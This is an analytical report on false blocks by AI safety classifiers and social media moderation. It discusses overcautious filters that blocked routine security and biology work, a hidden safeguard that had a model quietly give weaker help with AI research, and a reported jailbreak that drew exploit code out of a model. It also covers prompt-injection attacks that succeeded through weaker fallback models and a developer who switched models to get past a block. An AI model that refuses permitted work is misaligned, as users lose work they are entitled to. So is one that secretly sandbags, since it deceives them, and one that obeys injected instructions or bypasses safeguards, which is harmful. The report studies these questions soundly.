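Rewording a blocked request leaves the check in place, and if a harmless user adds context, the monitor may classify the request correctly. But someone with a harmful aim can also reword and try again, which weakens protection if the monitor relies more on wording than on purpose. Frequent false blocks could make this worse by teaching harmless users to avoid alarming words, as some social media users do with coded language. Harmless users' requests would then be harder to tell apart from those of people hiding a harmful aim.

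### Moving to another tool or model

There is little direct evidence beyond anecdotes of how often people switch models after a refusal. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), an interview study about refusals in mental health conversations, one participant moved from ChatGPT to Gemini after being refused. Others came to accept the refusal or abandoned the system.

A software developer's blog post, techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), gives a more detailed account. The developer asked Claude Code to look for security problems in a product they were working on. It found one that needed only a one-line fix, but a safeguard then stopped the work. Applying for an exemption required identity documents and a wait of several business days, with no guarantee of approval. The developer instead used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The model confirmed the flaw,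 helped fix it and checked the result.

If a person moves to another company's chatbot, their requests are checked only to the extent that the new company has its own checks. If they run an open-weight model themselves, there may be no external monitor. The first company also can't see their later requests, so it loses the chance to detect patterns of misuse across conversations. In the developer's case, the block seems to have delayed a security fix without preventing any harm.

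techtipsy argues that such safeguards make the world less safe, because criminals use unrestricted models anyway while legitimate developers lose a useful tool. This argument is strongest for tasks that an unrestricted model can do equally well. When the blocked model is much more capable, a criminal who switches also loses that capability, and the block may still prevent harm. One developer's experience can't show which situation is more common. A company could learn more by comparing how many customers leave after a false block with how many leave after a similar request goes through.

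## How AI companies loosen and tighten their filters

Companies often loosen their filters after complaints and tighten them after someone gets past them. Anthropic did both with Claude Fable 5 and its successors between June and November 2026 and publicly explained most of the changes.

When a company reports fewer blocks, it may have raised the threshold for blocking, improved the classifier, or changed its policy to allow requests it used to consider too risky. Readers can't tell which from the number of blocks alone, so what the company reports about misses also matters.

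### June: a strict launch and a hidden safeguard

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. It offered Mythos 5 only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5's filters covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing model). When a filter flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, answered it instead.

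The biology filter was especially broad. Anthropic's earlier filters had blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. In its launch announcement, Anthropic explained the broader filter with a test in which models predicted how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapies. Models of Mythos 5's class did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task, and the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

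Anthropic said the filters triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, but the rate could be much higher in a few professions. If 3% of sessions involved security or biology work and all of them triggered a fallback, along with 1% of the rest, the average would still be just under 4%.

Early reports from security staff fit this pattern. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told the trade publication CSO that Fable 5 had passed routine defensive tasks to Opus 4.8, including incident response, detection and basic forensics. These were one person's initial tests, but they suggest that the filter reacted to the subject of cybersecurity as much as to signs of an attack.

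Anthropic also published evidence on whether its filters miss harmful requests. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Another partner found that Fable 5 didn't comply with any harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, even when they used one of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. These results suggest that the filters were hard to defeat, but they don't show whether a narrower margin would have worked as well.

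#### The safeguard users could not see

Most of the early anger concerned a different safeguard. Anthropic disclosed in Fable 5's system card, a 319-page document about the model's safety tests, that the model would deliberately give weaker help with cutting-edge AI development without telling the user. Goldman (2026) describes the reaction in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called the policy "anti-science". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would use its best model for AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.

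On 10 June Anthropic apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard for weak points, so it has to be robust, whereas a hidden one can target a narrower set of requests and cause very few false positives. Anthropic also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the filters.

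Hiding a safeguard may therefore reduce the number of false blocks, but it makes each one worse. A user who sees a fallback notice can reword the request or try another product, but one who unknowingly receives a weakened answer may build on it and can't report the error. Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop this category of restrictions altogether.

Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. This can't be compared with the 5% figure, which covers visible fallbacks in other subjects and is a share of sessions rather than traffic.

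### July: a stricter filter after a reported bypass

On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on both models after learning of the bypass Amazon researchers had found. Anthropic then suspended access for all users because it could not verify their nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic reported that this classifier blocked the bypass in over 99% of cases. It also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

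The 99% figure is the classifier's recall for one known technique, and it doesn't measure how well the classifier would catch a new one. According to Anthropic, the danger the classifier removed was also small. The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. In Anthropic's tests, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, reproduced the exploit code.

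If attackers can get the same help from a weaker model, blocking it in Fable 5 prevents little harm, and the extra false blocks are hard to justify by that benefit alone. Opus 4.8, which receives the blocked requests, was one of the models that could do the task. The new classifier's main benefit may have been to reassure the government, which had just shown that it could take the whole product off the market. A company in that position risks a reaction from the regulator, as well as the damage an attacker does, when its classifier misses a harmful request.

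Anthropic proposed a way to make such reactions more proportionate. Together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a scale that scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far its results go beyond what existing tools provide
- how many different attacks it helps with
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily someone can find it

The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. An agreed scale could keep a company from adding a broad filter in response to a minor bypass, as long as governments also accept the scores.

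#### Why Fable 5 seemed to have become worse

After the July return, many users believed that Anthropic had made the model itself less capable. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, by the developer paddo (2026), traces the apparent decline to fallback. The benchmark operator BridgeBench reran its tests and found that the underlying model had not changed. A classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8, so the score reflected the work of both models.

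Safety filters are especially likely to flag debugging by mistake, because looking for the cause of a crash can resemble looking for a weakness to exploit. If a benchmark records only the final answers, testers can't tell whether a lower score comes from a weaker model or a stricter filter. They also have to record which model answered each task.

### August: a narrower biology filter

By August, users were partly joking when they complained about Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes one observer's quip that the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Other users reported that harmless requests had stopped their sessions mid-task.

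On 7 August Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the new version cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Users could expect far fewer fallbacks when they asked about symptoms, lab results or biology coursework. The filter still covered virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists and drug developers could not use Fable 5 for much of their work.

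How much this helped a particular user depends on what share of their fallbacks came from biology. If that share is s, cutting biology fallbacks by 85% reduces the total by 0.85 × s. The total would fall by 68% in a chat service where biology causes 80% of fallbacks, but by only 8.5% in a coding tool where it causes 10%, a change most programmers would barely notice.

Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what its classifier should catch, adding detailed exceptions for harmless uses and consulting experts inside and outside the company. It then produced new training data from these rules and retrained the classifier. Anthropic says the new classifier is better at telling harmless biology from dual-use biology, which can serve both beneficial and harmful ends.

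The 85% figure isn't enough to confirm that improvement. In the bell-curve model of scores, a classifier with a separation of 3 has a false-block rate of 8.8% at 95% recall and 1.5% at 80% recall. An operator could cut false blocks by more than 80% just by raising the threshold, but misses would quadruple. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement gives no miss rate from before or after the change.

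### September and November: Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (Anthropic, 2026) presents the model partly as a response to customer feedback on price, data retention and safeguards. Anthropic reported 60% fewer false positives from the cybersecurity filters and, according to paddo, expected Claude Code users to see about 60% fewer interventions per session.

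Part of this drop came from a policy change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the new models explains that Fable 5.1 lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code, while paddo notes that requests for exploits and penetration testing still went to Opus 4.8. Finding vulnerabilities was most of what the Amazon technique had achieved in June, so Anthropic was allowing much of the same work two months after adding a filter against that technique.

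The system card also says that Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking. A wider margin can still come with fewer false positives because the card defines them as uses "the classifier is not intended to block". Anthropic intends to block the harmless requests inside the margin, so they may not count as false positives. The expected drop in interventions per session is more useful to a programmer because it doesn't depend on whether Anthropic intended the block.

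Some evidence suggests that the looser filters remained hard to defeat. According to paddo, the testing company Trajectory Labs sent 6,500 requests to Fable 5.1 over 74 hours and could not get it to produce a working exploit by itself. The testers obtained four exploits, each with the help of a second, weaker model. Anthropic had found no jailbreak of critical severity. These tests measure resistance to determined attackers, not the share of ordinary harmful requests that the filters miss.

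Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing across the chat application, Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%.

These figures give a rough idea of which filter interrupted users more. If cybersecurity caused a share c of Fable 5.1's blocks and biology caused the rest, then

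60c + 40(1 − c) = 55,

so c = 0.75. About three-quarters of the blocks would have come from cybersecurity. The estimate is sensitive to rounding, however. If each percentage could be off by 2.5 points, the share could be anywhere from half to nearly all.

Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as those of Fable 5.1. If so, the classifier probably improved, because a higher threshold alone would have let more attacks through. The block counts don't show whether it did, because they include correct blocks as well as false ones. The 60% reduction reported for September counts false positives, while the 60% reduction for November counts all blocks, so the two can't be combined into an 84% fall in false blocks in cybersecurity since the summer.

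### Is the wide margin justified?

Anthropic's main argument for the wide margin is that it allowed an earlier release of Fable 5. The company estimates that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed general access by weeks or months. With the wide margin, programmers, lawyers and analysts could use the model at once, while biologists temporarily got answers from a weaker one. The biologists lost little compared with a delay, since a delay would also have kept Fable 5 from them.

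Its second argument is about the harm that a missed request could cause. Anthropic's assessments found that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon help that they could not find elsewhere. The text of a request often doesn't reveal its purpose. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research into components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A filter that checks only the request may be unable to tell a drug developer from someone who has copied a drug developer's wording.

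The margin also protects against jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks get only slightly more past a filter. If the filter starts blocking well before requests become dangerous, the extra requests that get through are probably harmless. Anthropic says that the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June were of this minor kind. With a narrow margin, the same techniques might have reached harmful material.

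Critics can accept much of this and still think the margin is too wide. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, praised Fable 5 but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", according to Goldman. Lee's experience raises a more serious problem, because a filter that blocks incident response hinders defenders. A false block can then let an attack succeed, and Anthropic's argument about catastrophic misuse leaves out that harm.

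The margin also affects work unrelated to security. In paddo's account of Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks in fields such as physics simulation and computer-aided design, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, a difference of about three tasks. Both use the same underlying model, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which its cybersecurity filters intervened.

This is weaker evidence than paddo suggests. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so if the errors are independent, the gap is less than two standard errors of the difference. Anthropic's explanation makes it less likely that the gap is due to chance. But the company also says the test used "earlier, less precise" filters, so the filters that users received in September may have lowered the score by less than five points.

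#### From an early release to a pause

By the end of November, Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep pace with development, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI developers need to slow down enough to proceed safely, and described voluntary steps the company had taken.

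The threshold formula gives one explanation for the change. As models become more capable, a miss can do more harm, so the threshold for blocking has to fall. Unless the classifier improves as quickly, the margin grows until it covers much of the work people want the new model for. Releasing the model early with a wide margin then gives users little they don't already have.

A pause denies the model to every harmless user, but it creates no false blocks in the usual sense because nobody can send a request. A company that counted only blocked requests would therefore wrongly record the pause as an improvement.

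### When fallback sends attacks to a weaker model

A strict filter is easier to accept when blocked requests fall back to a weaker model. If the user loses only the difference between the two models' answers, a false block does less harm than a refusal, and the formula gives a lower threshold. This benefit shrinks as the gap between the models grows. It may also be small in a long task, where one poor answer from the weaker model can spoil the steps that follow.

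Whether falling back to a less capable model improves safety depends on who is attacking. If a user wants help with a weapon, the weaker model gives less useful help. But in a *prompt injection*, an outsider hides instructions in a web page or file so that a user's agent will follow them. The user then needs the model that best resists such instructions, which may be the stronger one.

paddo summarises evidence of this problem from the system card for Fable 5.1. In one test of attacks on coding agents, 64% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 went to a fallback model. Every successful attack came from a fallback response rather than from one of the 2,826 responses that Fable 5.1 wrote itself. In tests of agents that operate a computer, 21 of the 29 successful attacks ran on a fallback model.

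The comparison exaggerates Fable 5.1's advantage because the filter had already removed the requests that looked most dangerous, and Fable 5.1 might have failed on some of those too. But Anthropic found that falling back to weaker models makes the whole system behave slightly worse than Mythos 5.1 alone, because those models comply with some requests that Mythos would refuse.

A company could reduce this risk by matching its response to the threat. A biology student's question can go to a weaker model with little danger. When the filter detects hidden instructions in a file, stopping the action or asking the user would be safer than giving the file to a model that is easier to fool.

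### Verifying users instead of loosening the filter for everyone

A company can also keep its filter strict for the public and relax it for people whose identity and work it has checked. This can reduce false blocks even if the classifier stays the same, because harmful requests should be rarer among vetted users.

Suppose that requests to test a company's network for weaknesses are 1,000 times as common among harmful requests as among harmless ones. If one in 100,000 requests from the public is harmful, a public request to test a network has about a 1% chance of being harmful. If one in 10 million requests from vetted users is harmful, the same request from a vetted user has about a 0.01% chance. An AI company that blocks requests with more than a 0.1% chance of being harmful should therefore block this request from the public and allow it from a vetted user.

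The calculation depends on how well the company vets users. Attackers have a strong reason to obtain or steal vetted accounts, and vetted users can be malicious. But a company that knows who its users are can investigate misuse and withdraw their access, which may deter some of them.

Anthropic has expanded this kind of access in stages. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes how Project Glasswing began in April by giving a small group of organisations the company's most capable model, so that they could fix vulnerabilities before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic later set up a Cyber Verification Program for security work and a Life Sciences Verification Program for biology. By November, organisations in either field could apply for access to Mythos, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

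OpenAI similarly reroutes suspected cybersecurity requests to a less capable model and gives verified users broader access through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. Under both companies' systems, a person whose harmless work triggers the filter can apply for an exemption, so the user has to correct the company's error.

#### Delay, privacy and exclusion

Applying for verification takes time, which matters most when the need is urgent. The developer who turned to an open-weight model after Claude Code stopped a security fix would have had to wait several business days for a decision. A hospital under attack can't wait that long, so it would need to have applied in advance. Verification therefore suits people who do sensitive work every week, but it does little for someone who asks an occasional question and would never think of applying.

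Verification also reduces privacy, since applicants may have to hand over identity documents and describe their work. Strict filters can affect privacy even without verification. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including business customers' data. It said the records would help it detect attacks spread over many requests and reduce false positives. To correct its filter's mistakes, a company needs to see some of the requests the filter blocked.

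Business customers objected to this in particular, and Anthropic changed the arrangement in September. TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* describes automated monitoring that runs on the customer's own cloud service, though Anthropic will still analyse some data when there is substantial evidence of misuse. This gives customers more control but may leave Anthropic with fewer examples of false blocks to learn from.

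Some people can't get verified at all. According to paddo, the Life Sciences Verification Program accepted only US organisations in September, which ruled out a university laboratory in Kenya or Brazil however harmless its research. Students, hobbyists and freelancers may have no organisation to vouch for them. In the June suspension, Anthropic itself had no quick way to verify nationality, so a restriction on foreign nationals cut off everyone.

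Being accepted into the cybersecurity programme may not solve the problem either. paddo cites a commenter on the forum Hacker News who was in the programme and still found Fable unusable for writing rules that detect attacks. Another said the programme lifts safeguards for a whole organisation rather than for individual users. If that is right, a company with 10,000 employees could get broader access for all of them even if only 20 do security work, and an intruder would need to take over just one account to use it.

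Anthropic's Claude Security avoids some of these difficulties by limiting what customers can do with the model. The product uses Mythos to scan a customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggest repairs, and any Claude Enterprise customer can use it without joining the cybersecurity programme. Customers receive the findings but can't give the model their own instructions. This makes misuse harder without requiring a filter to infer each user's intentions, but it helps only with scanning and repairing code. An analyst investigating a break-in still has to use Fable, with its filters, or apply for access to Mythos.

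## What content moderation on large platforms shows

Social media platforms have run automatic checks for longer than AI chatbot companies have, and they publish more about the results. Their reports cover YouTube's decision to become stricter in 2020 and the decision by Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to become more lenient in 2025.

### How a post passes through the checks

A platform first computes a short code, called a hash, for each upload and blocks the upload if its hash matches that of a banned image or video. Some hashes are designed to change little when someone crops or compresses a file, so that altered copies still match. Matching is fast, but it misses new material and can't distinguish a propagandist's copy of a video from a journalist's. YouTube removes re-uploads of known violations automatically and normally sends other flagged videos to a human reviewer.

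A classifier gives each new post a risk score. The platform removes posts that score above a high threshold, leaves up those below a low one, and has people review the rest. The author of a removed post can appeal.

*Trading nuance for scale?*, a study of moderation decisions in the EU, found that automation was associated with faster enforcement and manual moderation with longer delays. Delays matter most for live video, which may be over before a reviewer opens it, and for posts that spread quickly. If the number of people who have seen a post doubles every 20 minutes, it grows 64-fold during a two-hour delay.

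A platform can limit a post's reach while it waits for review, for example by no longer recommending it. Suppose that leaving up a harmful post does nine times as much damage as removing a harmless one. If the platform can only leave posts up or remove them, it should remove any post with more than a 10% chance of being harmful. Suppose also that limiting reach prevents 80% of the damage from a harmful post, and that limiting a harmless post does a tenth as much damage as removing it. The platform should then limit posts with more than about a 1.4% chance of being harmful and remove only those above 33%. It would remove fewer harmless posts but limit the reach of many more.

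That tenth is too low for posts that depend on timing, such as a call to join a protest the same afternoon. Authors may also not notice that fewer people are seeing their posts. EU law lets them challenge such restrictions, and Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes with platforms, began accepting cases about demoted posts in March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026).

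### YouTube with fewer reviewers

When the pandemic kept many of its reviewers from working in 2020, YouTube let its automated systems remove videos that nobody had reviewed. The alternative was to remove only what the remaining staff had time to check, which would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos online. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that the company knowingly accepted lower accuracy in enforcing its policies on violent extremism and child safety.

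The removal totals below come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*, and the appeal counts come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*.

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% |
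| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos reinstated | About 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Reinstatements as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

Removals for violent extremism rose even faster, from about 260,000 to 921,000. Users appealed almost the same share of removals as before, but their appeals succeeded twice as often, which suggests that more of the removals were wrong. The comparison is imperfect because people may have uploaded different videos during lockdowns and YouTube assigned extra staff to appeals. The figures also don't show how many harmful videos would have stayed up under the other option, so they aren't enough to judge whether YouTube chose well.

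YouTube also reduced the harm from each false block. It normally gives a channel a strike, a formal penalty, when it removes a video for breaking the rules. During this period, it issued no strikes for videos removed without human review unless it was very confident that they broke the rules. As reviewers returned to work, YouTube shifted some review back to them, in the areas where they could have the most impact.

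#### Why appeals miss most errors

YouTube wrongly removed at least 161,000 videos, the number it reinstated on appeal. If it was wrong as often about unappealed removals as about appealed ones, the total would be about 5.6 million. The true number is probably in between, since people with harmless videos are more likely to appeal, but many of them don't.

Appeals can still disprove a platform's claims about its accuracy. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper by Meta staff, start from the fact that each successful appeal is a removal the platform itself admits was wrong. Let D be the number of removals, R the number reversed on appeal, and ε the largest plausible share of reversals that were themselves mistakes or goodwill gestures. The share of wrongful removals is then at least

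(1 − ε) × R / D.

If justified reversals make up a larger share of all removals than the error rate a platform promised, the platform has broken that promise, regardless of which users appealed. In one paper's example, a platform promises an error rate of 3%, removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of the removals, or 4.7%. It has missed its target unless more than 36% of those reversals were unjustified.

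For YouTube in the second quarter of 2020, the minimum error rate is about 1.4% if every reversal was justified. That would disprove a promised error rate of 1% but could neither confirm nor disprove one of 2%. Strictly, R should count only reversals of removals made in that quarter, and some of YouTube's reversals may be of earlier removals. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that a platform can lower R by granting fewer appeals, so a drop in reversals doesn't prove improvement.

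### Meta's looser rules

In January 2025 Meta announced a policy change under the title "More Speech and Fewer Mistakes". Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, excluding large spam attacks. Meta was removing millions of items a day, and at that rate each million removals would have included 100,000 to 200,000 mistakes.

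Meta kept looking for illegal and highly harmful content itself but began to rely more on users' reports for milder violations. It switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised the thresholds of others, and in some cases required several layers of review before removing content.

Meta reported that it had halved its moderation mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the reduction at more than 75% on a weekly basis. A company can achieve much of such a reduction just by removing fewer posts. According to EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*, Meta removed 3.4 million hateful posts in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.4 million a year earlier. If the same share of removals had been wrong in both quarters, the number of mistakes would still have fallen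 by 54%. The removal figures are worldwide, so they don't directly explain the US reduction.

The share of removals that were mistakes improved less clearly. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives a worldwide precision of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, and its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91% and 92% for mid-2026. The error rate had therefore fallen from somewhere between 10% and 20% to 8% or 9%, which is either little progress or a drop of more than half, depending on where in that range Meta started. Progress was also interrupted in late 2025, when a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

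Meta also reports that it wrongly removes fewer than one in 1,000 posts. This is compatible with one in ten removals being wrong, because Meta removes less than 1% of posts.

#### Did more harmful content get through?

Meta measures misses by *prevalence*, the estimated share of all views that go to content that breaks its rules. Meta said prevalence was largely unchanged after January 2025, with a few exceptions. Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose slightly at first, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%. The largest exception was violent and graphic content.

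| Period | Share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | Starting point |
| First quarter of 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and Meta's work to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Mainly new reviewer training, which changed how samples were labelled |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology |
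| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The share roughly tripled in 18 months, but it isn't clear from the table how much of the increase came from looser enforcement. Meta changed its labelling in 2025 and planned to start using AI to measure prevalence in 2026, so the later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones. Enforcement still seems to have mattered, because Meta partly blamed the first rise on its efforts to reduce mistakes and credited the fall at the end of 2025 to its detection technology.

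Better classifiers can avoid some of this trade-off. Between late 2025 and mid-2026, the prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta attributes the drop to large language models that closed gaps in enforcement. Facebook's overall precision did not fall over the same period.

#### Meta as its own judge

All these figures come from Meta. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that people label a sample of removed posts according to the company's rules, and a second and sometimes a third person checks each label. The measurement covers most but not all enforcement. If the labellers misread a rule in a way that matches the classifier's errors, they will mark those errors as correct.

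The digital rights organisation SMEX objects that Meta also changed its rules in January 2025, including how it assesses hate speech. If Meta now permits a kind of insult it used to ban, posts containing that insult no longer count towards the prevalence figures, even if just as many people see them.

Outside groups have found larger changes. *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. *Threats to US lawmakers spiked after Meta eased moderation* (eNCA, 2026) describes a steep rise in violent threats against members of Congress. Politics may have become more hostile over the same period, so neither finding proves that Meta's change caused the increase.

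Such increases can occur while Meta's averages stay stable. Suppose comments on lawmakers' pages receive one in 10,000 views, and the share that break the rules rises from 1% to 4%. The lawmakers would receive four times as much abuse, but prevalence across the whole platform would rise by only 0.0003 percentage points, too little to appear in figures rounded to the nearest 0.01.

#### Wrongful suspensions in 2026

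Meta's looser rules did not end complaints about false blocks. In March 2026 the company announced that AI would take over more decisions about accounts, including appeals. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes a couple who taught English to nearly a million followers and lost their accounts over alleged fraud. Meta rejected their appeal a week later and told them they couldn't request another review. The organiser of a Juneteenth group lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over. More than 60,000 people signed a petition asking for human review of appeals.

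Meta replied that its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. If both figures are right, the tools are more accurate, not just more lenient. The company also pointed out that its older systems had banned the five accounts The New York Times asked about, so those cases are not evidence against the new tools. But even if wrongful bans become less common, each one does more damage when nobody is available to correct it. An automated appeal helps little if the second system makes the same mistake as the first.

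Meta employees raised similar concerns in November. They told The Guardian that the AI systems often miss nuance, especially in languages other than English, and that wrongful removals have become harder for users to reverse (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*).

Some moderation mistakes could not be repaired because of when they happened. On 17 October 2026 Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) reports that Meta first blamed unusually high activity and the next day said its security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts. The usual measures would count this as one false block, quickly corrected, but restoring the account could not make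 up for the time the organisers lost during the protest.

In Brazil, President Lula's campaign accused Meta of restricting the campaign's accounts before the October election. Meta blamed technical errors and denied favouring either candidate. It told the electoral court that its measures included human review, within two hours, of any automatic restriction on the two presidential campaigns' advertising accounts. A company with billions of users could not provide such fast human review for all of them.

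### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to report how accurate their automated moderation is. The first reports in a common format cover the second half of 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the figures for eight platforms. Accuracy should mean the share of all decisions, both to remove content and to leave it up, that were correct.

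The three measures together reveal what kind of material a platform tested. If h is the share of tested items that broke the rules, then

1 − accuracy = h × [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision].

The first term in the square brackets counts misses and the second counts false blocks, both per harmful item. The last column of the table gives the solution of this equation for h.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of harmful items |
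|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | At most about 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | At most about 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 75% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Over 100%, which is impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% |

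Facebook missed nearly half of the harmful items and TikTok missed about 6%, even though Facebook's accuracy was higher, at 100% compared with 91.8%. Facebook seems to have counted ordinary posts, nearly all of which are harmless, so a system that removed nothing would also have been at least 99% accurate. TikTok's figures fit a sample of almost entirely rule-breaking material. Snapchat's three figures can't describe the same set of decisions, so it must have calculated at least one on different data or in a different way.

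YouTube's recall figure may count only the videos that its systems removed without human help, since YouTube normally sends flagged videos to reviewers. If the figure also counted videos flagged for review, it would mean that the systems missed nearly all violating videos.

Agarwal and colleagues point out that the law doesn't define accuracy, so a platform could report the share of its decisions that were not overturned on appeal. By that measure, YouTube's removals in the second quarter of 2020 were 98.6% accurate, even though half of all appeals succeeded.

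Estimated error rates can also differ between reports from the same company. Meta's DSA reports imply that 4% of automated removals on Facebook and 3% on Instagram were wrong. Its worldwide figures for the third quarter of 2025 imply that the error rate could be as high as 10% on Facebook and 13% on Instagram. The worldwide figures cover more countries and include decisions by human reviewers, but Meta's reports don't show how much either difference affects the error rate.

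TikTok's figures changed abruptly between the two halves of 2025. TikTok (2025) reported 27.8 million removals in the EU in the first half, with an accuracy of 99.2%. For the second half, Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* gives 112 million removals, and Social Media Today reports that 97.6% of automated decisions were correct. The new reporting format took effect between the two reports, so TikTok may have changed what it counts rather than how strictly it moderates.

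Platforms even define automation differently. Trujillo and colleagues found that X labelled almost none of its individual decisions as automated, although it made them almost instantly. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their reports but labelled no individual decisions as fully automated.

#### What outside reviewers found

Users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions to the platforms under the DSA, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Appeals Centre Europe, which reviews decisions from outside the platforms, examined nearly 600 removals between April 2025 and March 2026 and disagreed with the platform in 52% of them. In the same period, it examined more than 2,100 posts that users wanted taken down and disagreed with the decision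 to leave them up in 63% of cases.

These are disputed cases, so they are weak evidence about the average decision. But they show that a platform can be both too strict and too lenient about the same subject. For hate speech, the Centre overturned 45% of the removals it reviewed and 70% of the decisions to leave a post up. Changing the threshold would not fix both problems, but having reviewers apply the rules more consistently might.

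The Centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts but could review fewer than 150, because the platforms seldom supplied the relevant content. It overturned 35% of the suspensions it reviewed. When a platform sends nothing, the Centre can decide in the user's favour by default, but its decisions aren't binding. It took 65 days on average to reach a decision, which is far too long for someone who depends on an account for income.

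### Coded language as a workaround

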